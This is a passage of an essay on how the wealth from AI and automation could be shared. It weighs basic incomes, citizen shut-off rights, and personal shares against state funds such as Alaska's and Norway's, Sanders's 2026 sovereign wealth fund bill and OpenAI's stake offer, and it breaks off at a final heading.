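Owners could keep supporting everyone else even without any threat from the people they support. Suppose ten people own all the robots, and each pays $10 out of every $100 to support everyone else. All ten would be richer if they stopped together. But if one stops alone, the other nine pay for a court that takes $20 from that owner. So each keeps paying because each expects the others to enforce the rule.

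The arrangement breaks down if all ten agree to drop it. Trammell and Ho admit that the logic is fragile. The same logic would sustain voluntary gifts just as well, if the rich refused to deal with anyone who didn't give, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who would want to depend on that.

Today's pensioners are also a weaker precedent than they seem. They paid taxes for decades, their children still do, and most workers expect to retire one day. A government that abandoned them would anger the people whose labour it needs. Under full automation, the government would no longer need anyone's labour. But people without capital would still be a large majority of voters, and they could insist on support as long as their votes counted.

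Trammell and Patel even expect redistribution to get easier while democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax the rich heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses, and that reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than income from work. These are good reasons to expect high taxes on capital in a working democracy, but they matter much less if the democracy stops working, as Drago and Laine worry it might.

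### A right to switch the machines off

Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to steer technology so that the economy always needs human labour, as some people want to do. But they think people can also have influence because they are able to disrupt production, not only because production needs them. They compare this influence to physical fitness, which people once got from their work. When work became less physical, people went to the gym instead, and a society without labour might similarly have to create the leverage that labour used to provide.

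Trammell and Ho rank the ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give people. A universal basic income gives people little control beyond their votes in elections. A state investment fund lets the government act for them as a shareholder, while personally owned shares let them cast shareholder votes and collect dividends themselves. The option that gives the most control is what they call a "kill switch", where each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device that could redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

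Using the switches for temporary shutdowns would work much like a strike. Suppose a country's AI equipment earns $1 billion a day and each of its 100 million citizens controls an equal part. If 20 million people switch theirs off, the economy loses a fifth of that output. Each protester gives up $10 a day, which should discourage people from switching off for trivial reasons. One person acting alone would barely affect anyone. Unlike a shareholder's vote, the switch would work without a director's agreement or a judge's order.

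The power to destroy is more dangerous than the power to stop work. Trammell and Patel mention that a worker could in principle demand $100,000 a year by threatening to release a virus, though they want people to have much less power than that. A strike is fairly safe because it needs thousands of people to agree and the machines still work afterwards. Anyone who could blow up a power station would need no one's agreement, and governments would have a strong excuse to watch the whole population.

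Trammell and Ho acknowledge that even temporary switches carry serious risks. Criminals or a foreign army could hack them. Someone who controlled a hospital's electricity could hold its patients to ransom, so a sensible law would have to exempt hospitals and give each citizen only a small piece of replaceable capacity. The law could also require, say, a tenth of all citizens to act together before anything switched off. But then a central system would have to count them, and whoever ran it could refuse to carry out the result.

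Growth would also be a problem, because if the stock of AI equipment grew by 30 per cent a year and nobody fitted switches to the new machines, the original machines would make up only 27 per cent of the total after five years. If they also lost 30 per cent of their value each year, as AI chips do, their share would be less than 5 per cent. The law would therefore have to cover every new data centre, including those that companies might otherwise build abroad.

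A government that controlled a robot army could still collect the devices house by house, or arrest anyone who organised a shutdown. Doing that to millions of people would take more effort, and attract more attention, than changing entries in a share register. Shut-off rights might therefore make it harder for a government to ignore its people, but they are unlikely to stop one that is already willing to use force. A government would also have to agree to introduce these rights, which is more likely while people still have both votes and work.

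### Missed payments and seized property

Ordinary shares protect people best against someone who simply stops paying. A government can end a basic income by leaving it out of the next budget. Dividends don't need a yearly vote in parliament, and they continue if the company moves abroad, as Trammell and Ho note. Founders normally can't pay themselves a dividend on their ordinary shares without also paying the other holders. But they can keep the profits in the business for decades if they would rather grow it than pay dividends.

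A government that wants the money can get around these protections. It can tax dividends at 90 per cent without taking anyone's shares, which leaves the owners hardly better off than if it had cut their basic income. It can also take the property itself. Andersen and Ross report that almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized foreign oil companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Ecuador, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates set up new state companies to run what they had taken. Elsewhere, companies gave up part of their profits for fear of losing everything.

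The oil companies had contracts, expensive lawyers and often powerful governments at home. But their foreign shareholders couldn't vote in the countries that took the oil fields. Citizens who own shares in their own country's AI companies can vote there, and if millions of them own shares, a politician who proposes to seize the companies will probably lose. That protection comes from the elections, though. A government that no longer has to win them can take people's shares as well as stop their payments. (Whether AI systems would respect human property is a separate danger.)

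## The case for a stake rather than a payment

A government could pay a regular income to people who have lost their wages and leave the machines with their present owners. Nobody would need a share account or have to keep track of how chip companies perform. Anyone who wants people to own capital therefore has to explain what a stake would do for them that an equally generous payment would not.

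### A common inheritance

The oldest explanation is that some of the capital already belongs to everyone. In *Agrarian Justice*, which he wrote in the winter of 1795–96, Thomas Paine argued that nobody made the earth, so it was the common property of the human race before farming began. He thought farmers deserved to own the improvements they made, but nobody could separate those improvements from the land, so the farmers ended up owning the land as well. Paine concluded that every landowner owed the community a rent for the ground itself.

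Thomas Paine wanted to pay £15 to everyone who reached 21 and £10 a year to everyone from the age of 50. Rich and poor would both qualify, because he considered the payments a right rather than charity. An inheritance tax would fund them. Paine estimated England's total wealth at £1.3 billion and assumed that a thirtieth of it, about £43.3 million, passed to heirs each year. Taxing the £30 million that went to children at 10% and the rest at 20% would raise about £5.67 million. Pensions for 400,000 older people would cost £4 million and grants for 90,000 young adults £1.35 million, leaving about £317,000 for younger people who were blind or disabled. Some land reformers of the time, such as Thomas Spence, thought the plan too moderate.

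The basic rate of a tenth fits Paine's estimate that farming had made land ten times as valuable, so that nine tenths of its value came from the farmers. But he also proposed taxing other property. He argued that nobody could get rich alone on an island, so people owe society part of whatever they accumulate beyond what their own hands produce.

People now make the same claim about AI, because developers trained their models on text that millions of people wrote and built on research that taxpayers funded. Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, makes a narrower claim for workers. Employers pay workers only for their work, but they also record how workers do it and can use the records to build systems that replace them. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling harmful text to make ChatGPT safer. Film studios scanned the bodies of background actors, some of whom did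 not know what the studios would do with the scans. Ajunwa would treat such data as the workers' investment in automation, which would entitle them to part of the gains.

Each worker's share is hard to calculate. Ajunwa doesn't try to, and acknowledges that the data may be worth most in aggregate. Suppose a developer trains a model on the writing of a million people and earns £1 billion from it. The model would work just as well without any one person's writing, so a developer who bargained with the writers separately would pay each of them almost nothing. But there would be no model if they all refused, so by bargaining together they might get half of the £1 billion, or £500 each.

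The claim is therefore much stronger for a large group than for any individual, but the group includes people in many countries. A plan that gave AI shares to every American would leave out the Kenyan workers and everyone abroad whose writing went into the models. And if society owes people part of the value of AI, it can pay them in cash instead of shares. Paine wanted people to start adult life with some capital, and he imagined young couples buying a cow and some tools, but he would have paid them in money. Ajunwa's own proposals include a guaranteed income financed by firms that use workers' data to automate.

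### Independence

Meade preferred property to cash as a way to avoid his "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few owners receive nearly all income. High minimum wages would help people who kept their jobs, but employers would offer fewer jobs. Taxes and benefits could make incomes more equal, although very high tax rates would discourage work, saving and risk-taking. Property would still be as concentrated as before, and Meade thought this would be bad even if incomes were equal. Someone without property has to keep satisfying an employer or an official, while an owner can "snap his fingers" at either because he can live on his capital for a while.

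The size of the stake matters. A household that spends £2,000 a month could use £12,000 of savings to turn down bad jobs for six months. It would need £600,000 to live indefinitely on a return of 4 per cent after inflation.

Meade hoped that if everyone had a substantial amount of property, work would become largely a matter of choice. People could act, paint and write for others of the same income and status instead of flattering rich patrons. He called this a property-owning democracy, a term the philosopher John Rawls later used too. *A property-owning democracy* (2010) recounts that Rawls thought capitalism could not satisfy his principles of justice, even with a welfare state. In his view, a just society would have to give citizens in general enough productive property "from the outset" for them to cooperate as equals. Many readers had assumed Rawls was defending a generous welfare state,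 and he later admitted he had encouraged the misunderstanding, according to a review of the essay collection *Property-Owning Democracy*.

National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* objects that Rawls was ill-informed about how the American economy now works, and that even people who share his principles should not rely on his conclusions about it. Full automation poses another problem for his argument, because he wanted people to have property so that they could take part in production on equal terms. If machines did all the work, a shareholder would receive part of the output without cooperating with anyone to produce it.

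Meade's argument doesn't depend on people working, but it has a different weakness, which is that he compared property with benefits that people have to qualify for. An unconditional basic income would give officials much less power over recipients. Shareholders are also less independent than Meade's language suggests, since they rely on directors to pay dividends and on courts to protect their title.

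The main advantage that remains is the right to sell. Someone with £50,000 in shares can sell them to start a business, hire a lawyer or leave the country. Someone who receives £2,000 a year from the state would have to borrow to do that, and Trammell and Ho note that governments might forbid borrowing against future payments. But they also note that governments might restrict sales of the shares they hand out. A share that nobody can sell is much like a basic income that varies with company profits. People must be free to sell if they are to have the independence Meade described, and some will sell everything and end up with nothing.

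### Shares as insurance

The arguments from inheritance and independence apply to capital of any kind, but insurance is a reason to own AI companies in particular. Suppose AI is equally likely to succeed or disappoint, and a worker with £15,000 in savings will earn £10,000 next year if it succeeds and £40,000 if it disappoints. A £100 share in AI companies will be worth £180 if AI succeeds and £20 if it disappoints, which averages out to the £100 it cost.

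| Wage plus savings | AI disappoints | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Savings kept in cash | £55,000 | £25,000 |
| Savings put into AI shares | £43,000 | £37,000 |

The worker has £40,000 on average with or without the shares, but buying them narrows the gap between the outcomes from £30,000 to £6,000. The shares reduce this worker's risk because they gain value when the wage falls. They would add risk for someone with a secure income, or for a chip designer whose pay rises when AI succeeds.

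The example covers only one year's wages. A worker who stood to lose £30,000 a year for 20 years would need shares that were worth £600,000 more in one outcome than in the other, which would take an investment of £375,000. Few people whose jobs AI threatens have close to that much to invest, so most could get adequate insurance only if someone gave them the shares.

People who wait also get less insurance for their money. Suppose investors come to think AI has an 80 per cent chance of success. The share price rises to £148, and the worker's £15,000 buys about 101 shares. If AI succeeds, the worker has £28,200, only £3,200 more than with cash. If AI disappoints, the worker has about £13,000 less than with cash. By the time most people can see that AI threatens their wages, the price will probably have risen.

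The price of AI shares may even rise above what they are worth on average, because many people want insurance against the same event. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) estimates how large this effect could be. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI write almost all of the paper from an outline, and a preface lists some of its remaining faults.) In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. AI companies' dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level and other companies' to 1.2 times. If such a leap has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, investors pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares.

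At those prices the insurance is expensive. An investor with $10,000 can get $377 a year in dividends from AI shares or $752 from other shares. After the leap, the AI shares pay $1,208 and the others $902. The investor who chose AI shares gives up $375 a year, possibly for decades, to receive about $305 more a year afterwards.

The insurance is also incomplete, because founders and early backers hold much of the AI capital and some of the companies that will matter most don't exist yet. Chen suggests that people who can't insure themselves might reasonably want to stop AI even if they would probably gain from it, though according to the preface, the proof works only if AI poses no risk of extinction. Giving people a stake might therefore reduce opposition to AI as well as protect them.

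Share prices can fall even if AI succeeds and dividends rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates have to rise to persuade them. People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to save. Interest rates affect the price of every asset because a price reflects what future income is worth today. If a share pays £5 a year indefinitely and investors want a return of 5 per cent, they will pay £100 for it. If AI doubles the dividend to £10 but investors now want 12.5 per cent, they will pay only £80. An owner who lives on dividends has twice the income, but one who has to sell the share to pay the rent gets a fifth less than before.

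Economic theory doesn't settle whether faster growth would raise or lower share prices overall. Chow and colleagues say the effect depends heavily on how willing people are to shift their spending between the present and the future. It is also unclear how much investors have expected from AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, looks at American bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they would be expected to rise if the releases had convinced investors that growth was about to speed up sharply. But greater uncertainty could also have lowered rates, and evidence from those years is a poor guide to what investors expect in late 2026.

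A promised payment could insure people better than shares do. Chen considers a much larger leap, in which total consumption grows tenfold but the typical household's share drops to a twentieth of what it was, so the household consumes half as much as before. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30 per cent and wasted 27 per cent of the money, the household would still consume 3.5 times as much as before the leap. Such a promise protects people who have no savings, costs almost nothing until they need it, and doesn't require anyone to guess which companies will succeed. Shares are the better insurance mainly for people who doubt that the government would keep its promise.

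### Limits on the power of owners

Rawls also wanted to spread ownership so that a small part of society could not control the economy and, through it, politics. Spreading ownership would protect everyone, including people who have no interest in owning shares. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that when many citizens own guns, their neighbours are also safer from an oppressive government. The danger from concentrated wealth may already be growing. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets and did not turn their money into political power. Graham can no longer say this of all of them.

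Shares that start out widely spread may not stay that way. Britain tried to create a "shareholder democracy" in the 1980s, but ownership became more concentrated, according to IPPR's *Owning the Future*. The proportion of the British stock market owned by individuals and British pension funds has since collapsed.

Suppose 100 million citizens each receive one voting share, worth £10,000, in a national AI company, and a group of billionaires offers £11,000 for each share. Everyone who sells gains £1,000 over the share's value, and one person's sale has almost no effect on who controls the company. But if more than half of the citizens sell, the billionaires take control and everyone loses the protection that wide ownership gave them. Most countries ban people from selling their votes in elections for much the same reason.

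Wide ownership limits power only if it stays wide. Rawls proposed taxes and laws on inheritance that would keep breaking up large fortunes. A government could also forbid people to sell their shares, but that would take away the independence Meade wanted them to have. As a compromise, it could let people sell their right to dividends but not their voting rights. Those votes would also have to give people some real say in how companies use their machines, which small shareholders rarely have.

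### Why not give people the money?

Even someone who accepts all these arguments could ask why the state should choose what people own. As Trammell and Ho point out, food is at least as valuable as economic security, but it isn't obvious that the state should hand out food stamps rather than money. People with a basic income could use it to buy bonds, shares with or without votes, or a family farm. They could also buy no capital and trust that the next payment will arrive.

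Much of a stake's apparent advantage over a basic income comes from timing, because people would get the stake before AI companies became more valuable and the income afterwards. A fair comparison is between £10,000 of shares and £10,000 of cash on the same day. Someone who received the cash could buy the same shares at the same price.

Regular payments could also help people build up capital. Meade wrote the yearly growth of someone's property as

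*k* = *S*(*E* + *VK*)/*K*,

where *K* is the property, *V* the return on it, *E* the person's earnings and *S* the fraction of total income that the person saves. A worker who has £10,000, gets a 4 per cent return, earns £30,000 and saves a tenth of everything adds about 30 per cent to that property in a year. Without a wage, the property grows by only 0.4 per cent. But a basic income of £15,000 can take the place of *E*, and then the property grows by about 15 per cent. Someone with £10 million who gets 8 per cent and saves half of it grows richer by 4 per cent. So cash could preserve one of the main forces that let small owners catch up, as long as they saved some of it.

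Trammell and Ho's first possible answer to the economist is that people would save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Meade thought people were shortsighted about saving. Paine imagined an employer who excused low pay by saying that a worker would only waste higher wages, and replied that society could keep the money for the worker in a common fund. He argued that a worker's failure to use the money well was no reason for someone else to take it.

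This is a good argument for making people save part of their payment, as many workplace pension schemes do, but it doesn't show that the state should pick the assets. The argument also depends on how reliable the payment is. If the money is certain to arrive every month for life, people who spend all of it are not making an obvious mistake.

A better argument for giving people a stake rather than a payment is that concentrated control harms other people. Someone with £10,000 who is choosing between AI shares and a new kitchen thinks about their own income and comfort, and has no reason to count the small protection their shares would give everyone else. Too few people will therefore buy shares, and ownership will be more concentrated than most people would like. Governments pay for vaccines that people could buy themselves for the same reason. This argument supports only stakes that carry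 control and that people can't easily sell. Non-voting shares would do little more than cash to limit the largest owners' power.

Large funds invest more cheaply than small savers and have more to choose from, which is the remaining argument for a stake rather than a payment. Meade wanted small owners to pool their property in investment trusts, but people with cash can pool it without the government's help, and index funds already let them do so at very low cost. A state fund would have a clear advantage only if the best companies turned away all but very large investors. It could also combine everyone's votes, but the government would then hold that voting power.

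### Whether unequal wealth does any harm

Some people think the distribution of capital doesn't matter. Zvi would be content with plenty while others owned galaxies, and asks what anyone would do with a galaxy. Zvi also reports the view of Tom Holden, a critic of Trammell and Patel's essay, that only inequality in consumption matters. Suppose a woman owns £1 billion of robots, spends £50,000 a year and reinvests the rest. She lives no better than a neighbour who receives £50,000 from the state, and her investment makes the economy more productive. On Holden's view, her fortune does the neighbour no harm.

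Patel disagrees and thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year. Zvi is unmoved and cites a meta-study in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. But that research covers societies where most people can earn a living, so we can't infer from it how people would feel if they depended entirely on others.

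Zvi accepts one argument against inequality, that great wealth soon becomes power. The woman with £1 billion of robots may live modestly, but she can still decide where the next power station goes. A reader of Zvi's essay added that people with no stake in the existing order may stop respecting property rights, including hers. If a society could reliably stop wealth from turning into power, a generous payment would be enough for most purposes. Paine, who wrote "I care not how affluent some may be, provided that none be miserable", might have been satisfied with that too.

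### Private control of investment

Some political theorists on the left object that a property-owning democracy would leave untouched what they see as the real wrong of capitalism, which is that private investors decide what a society will build, largely by guessing what other investors will pay for it. Even if every citizen held an equal stake in the economy and most of them preferred new hospitals to more data centres for advertising, their investment funds would still put the money wherever they expected the highest profit. The citizens would own the result without having chosen it, and might reasonably feel that it had little to do with them.

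This objection would apply even after full automation, unlike the older complaint that owners exploit their workers. Its supporters want citizens to plan investment together through democratic bodies. The usual reply is that planners can't gather all the information prices now provide, though some socialist economists think local bodies could make the large decisions and still use markets to learn what people want. The objection doesn't favor cash payments over a stake, because a basic income would also leave investment in private hands. It is a reason to prefer a public fund that citizens can direct over shares in each person's name.

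## Ways to spread ownership, their record and what they would pay

A government can tax the owners of machines and pay everyone cash, which shares the income but not the ownership. It can instead own shares through a sovereign wealth fund, or put shares in each person's name, which is called universal basic capital. Cash gives citizens the least control and personal shares usually give the most, though Trammell and Ho allow that a fund could give more if it answered to voters and used its shareholder votes aggressively.

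The main question about cash payments is how much tax they would require. Paying $20,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends. The two kinds of ownership can also be judged on their historical record, which is more discouraging for personal shares.

### Shares for individuals

In October 1992 Russia began issuing every citizen, children included, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. Nearly 150 million people could swap their vouchers for shares in state companies, hand them to an investment fund or sell them for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would be worth two Volga cars. But prices rose about 26-fold that year, and many people sold their vouchers to buy food. In early 1993 a voucher sold for around $5.

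Company insiders got better terms than people who kept their vouchers. Under the most popular option, managers and workers could buy 51 per cent of the votes in their own company at a price based on book values that inflation had made almost meaningless. Joseph Blasi and colleagues surveyed Russian firms for *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997) and found that insiders owned about 65 per cent of the typical privatised company in 1994 and 58 per cent in 1996. Workers held more of those shares than managers did, but managers usually controlled the company.

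Several of the oligarchs' great fortunes came from a separate scheme that people often confuse with the vouchers. In 1995, three years after giving shares to everybody, the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in its best oil and metals companies as security. One bank lent $170 million against 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel, a giant mining company, and the bank's owners ended up with the company when the government didn't repay.

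Czechoslovakia made quick sales harder. From 1992 adults could buy a book of 1,000 investment points for 1,035 crowns, about a week's pay. They could bid the points for shares or entrust them to a fund, but could not sell them. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round and put roughly 72 per cent of the points into funds. Viktor Kožený attracted hundreds of thousands of them to his Harvard funds, which had no connection to the university, by promising to pay back ten times the book's price.

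The people who ran the funds now controlled companies that other people owned. Some of them stripped the companies, which Czechs called tunnelling. For example, a manager who controlled a factory through savers' shares, and owned none of it personally, could have it sell a machine worth 10 million crowns to the manager's private firm for 2 million. The manager would gain 8 million crowns at the shareholders' expense, and each saver would lose too little to go to court over. A Czech court eventually sentenced Kožený to ten years in prison in his absence, since he was living in the Bahamas. By the end of the decade, most large Czech companies each had a dominant shareholder or a small group in control.

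Britain sold its state companies rather than giving them away. In November 1984 the government sold just over half of British Telecom at 130 pence a share, with 50 pence due at once, and more than two million people bought shares. The part-paid shares closed at 93 pence on the first day, so someone who had paid £200 for 400 shares could sell them that evening for £372. The gain on about 3 billion shares came to £1.3 billion, which went to buyers at taxpayers' expense. People with no savings, who had owned a small part of British Telecom through the state, owned less of it after the sale and missed the profit.

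Buyers were free to sell, and many did. British Aerospace had roughly 158,000 shareholders after its sale in 1981 and about 27,000 a year later. The number of Britons who owned shares roughly tripled during the 1980s, but most of the new owners held shares in only one or two companies. According to the Office for National Statistics, individuals owned 28 per cent of the British stock market by value in 1981 and about 11 per cent in 2022, by which time foreign investors owned more than half. Privatisation didn't reverse the decline in individual ownership, which had begun by the 1960s as pension funds grew.

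A ban on selling shares would have kept more people as registered shareholders, but it would not have helped the Czech savers much, because their losses came from having no control over the people who managed their shares.

### Universal basic capital in 2026

California took up universal basic capital in an order in May 2026. An order can't create a sizeable programme by itself, because only the legislature can appropriate money. Giving $10,000 of shares to each of the state's 39 million people would cost $390 billion, more than the state's own annual budget. At a payout of 4 per cent, each person would receive $400 a year.

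The federal government already spreads ownership on a small scale. Under a July 2025 law, it puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child can't withdraw it until about age 18. If the shares return 5 per cent a year after inflation, the account will hold about $2,400 by then, enough to pay $96 a year. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose parents add the full amount every year would have about $143,000 at the same return, so the accounts could widen the wealth gap between children despite the equal grants.

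### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a collective fund since 1982. The state's constitution requires at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $108,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents.

The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped people working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs that make up for anyone who works less. But these payments were only one or two thousand dollars, and people might respond quite differently to one they could live on.

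Politicians have found it easier to take money from the dividend than from the fund itself. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend needs an annual appropriation like any other spending. Since 2018 the legislature has also drawn on the fund to pay for government, so dividends now come out of the same money as schools and roads. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much.

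A 4 per cent payout, all spent on dividends, could have given each resident about $4,300 in 2025. The money not paid as dividends funded public services and helped the state avoid an income tax. Paying a smaller dividend instead of taxing income favoured the better off, because a smaller dividend costs everyone the same amount, while a tax would have taken most from people with high incomes.

Norway's fund is about 25 times as large, at around $2 trillion, and pays nothing directly to citizens. The government may spend roughly the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year, through the ordinary budget. Trammell and Ho therefore regard it as closer to universal basic services, meaning free provision of what people need, than to a basic income. The fund holds around $360,000 for each Norwegian, so 3 per cent is nearly $11,000 a year. It is the best evidence that a democracy can build a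 public stake large enough to make a real difference to its people.

The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. It has avoided some companies on ethical grounds, but even a public owner with ethical rules can find it hard to give up profits. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

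Texas set up a sovereign wealth fund in 1845, before the United States had an oil industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education. Almost all such funds began with oil, minerals or land that a government already owned, but a fund for AI would have to begin with shares the government does not own.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders would take the shares through a tax. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, applies to any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics or AI models above a certain size. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund for nothing, leaving its existing owners with half the company. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would first have to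 split off the AI part.

The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not protect themselves with special voting shares. If SpaceX spun off its AI business with the same shareholders and voting rights, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 84 to 42 per cent. The fund would have 50 per cent, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one if every other shareholder opposed it.

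A commission of seven would cast these votes and choose as many company directors as the shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The bill lets the fund's directors put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. That removes one of the main obstacles ordinary shareholders face when they want a company to do something other than make money. Sanders says the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

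Senator Bernie Sanders's design is stronger on control than on income. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5 per cent of the fund's value could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms make no profit. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's net income would be $261 billion a year.

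Congress would also decide each year whether to spend the money on payments to individuals or on health care, schools and housing. What people received would therefore depend on an annual vote, as it does in Alaska.

Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It hasn't passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

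### OpenAI's offer and Trump's purchases

OpenAI has proposed giving some of its shares to the US government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had talked with White House officials for more than a year about donating 1 to 5 per cent of its shares to start a public wealth fund without taxpayers' money. The talks were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Sam Altman also wants other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent. OpenAI has announced no transfer since. A gift avoids a fight over expropriation, but the giver can choose the terms, including whether the shares carry voting rights.

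Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written more about taxes. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, he suggested that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He named universal capital accounts as another possibility. When President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

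Trump said that such stakes would make the American public "essentially" a partner in the industry, and Hale (2026) quotes him in the headline *'It would make 'em rich'*. So far, though, the government has bought into companies mostly for industrial and security reasons, and it hasn't paid the public anything from its stakes. On 1 December 2026 it held stakes in 41 companies, from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

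In 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of grants into about 10 per cent of Intel. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times as much, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). That is roughly $44.5 billion, or $131 for each American. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the public gained wealth on paper but very little control.

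The government may take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump said on 24 November that he had thought about it. A week later there was no size, price or timetable, and he had not raised the idea with the company, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned against it, Charles (2026) reports in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*.

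Buying Nvidia shares at the market price would do much less for the public than receiving them free. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 4.5 per cent to buy them, it would owe $4.5 billion a year in interest, while a 4 per cent payout would bring in $4 billion. Citizens would gain only if the shares rose by more than the difference. Intel's shares did, but the government can't count on a similar gain from Nvidia, whose success is already well known.

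### What each plan would pay

A fund can't last if it pays out much more than its investments earn after inflation. The table assumes a payout of 4 per cent a year, shared equally among 340 million people.

| Fund | Value | Payment per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a company worth $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 |
| 5% of a company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $82 |
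| 50% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $820 |
| Fund needed for $20,000 a year | $170 trillion | $20,000 |

The second row, a payment of $6 a year, is roughly what OpenAI has offered. At the company's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, the payment would be a little over $7. The offer would establish a principle, and the fund might grow, but $6 a year would not replace wages.

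To pay $20,000 a year, the $7 trillion fund would have to grow about 24-fold, to around what all American households are worth today. This would take 47 years if the fund grew by 7 per cent a year after making its payments, 28 years at 12 per cent, and about 12 years at 30 per cent. People who expect full automation have growth rates like 30 per cent in mind. If AI progressed slowly, the payments would stay small, but most people would still have wages.

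In a case between those two, AI might take many jobs within ten years while competition kept AI companies' profits, and so their share prices, fairly low. A fund that held only AI shares would then pay little just when people needed it. Most of the gain from AI would have gone to customers, and a government would need a broader tax to collect any of it.

### A regulator that owns shares

A government with a large stake in AI companies would lose money whenever it regulated them strictly. If a safety rule cut the value of the $7 trillion fund by a tenth, everyone's yearly payment would drop by $82, and voters might notice that before any improvement in safety. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict about OpenAI's offer in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public shareholders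 as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

The government already has a similar interest, because it taxes company profits at 21 per cent. A 5 per cent stake would give it about 4 cents more of each dollar of profit, so OpenAI's gift would hardly change its incentives. A 50 per cent stake would bring its total claim to around 60 cents of each dollar and create a serious conflict of interest.

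Norway mostly avoids the conflict between owning companies and regulating them by investing abroad, where its government doesn't write the rules. Sanders relies on a commission separate from the regulators, and his bill requires it to promote public safety and worker welfare as well as financial solvency. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the government on company boards would create perverse incentives of its own. The same owner would hold half of each competing company and might prefer that none of them start a price war. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but directors who all answer to the same seven people might avoid competing without being told to.

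Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that a state owner would never let the companies fail. The bill bans the use of the fund for bailouts, but in a crisis Congress could quickly repeal the ban or rescue a company with other money. Private ownership does not rule out bailouts either, since governments rescued banks in 2008 without having owned any of their shares.

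Control of the stakes also passes from one government to the next. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how to use the holdings for their own goals after the 2028 election. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public ownership, complain that Trump's deals have involved little or no public debate. They point out that governments own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and other large companies abroad, and they see public shares as a way to give citizens a say in what AI companies do. But citizens would have that say only through whoever governs, and a president who could influence the commission would have more power over AI than any founder has now.

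### If AI shares fall

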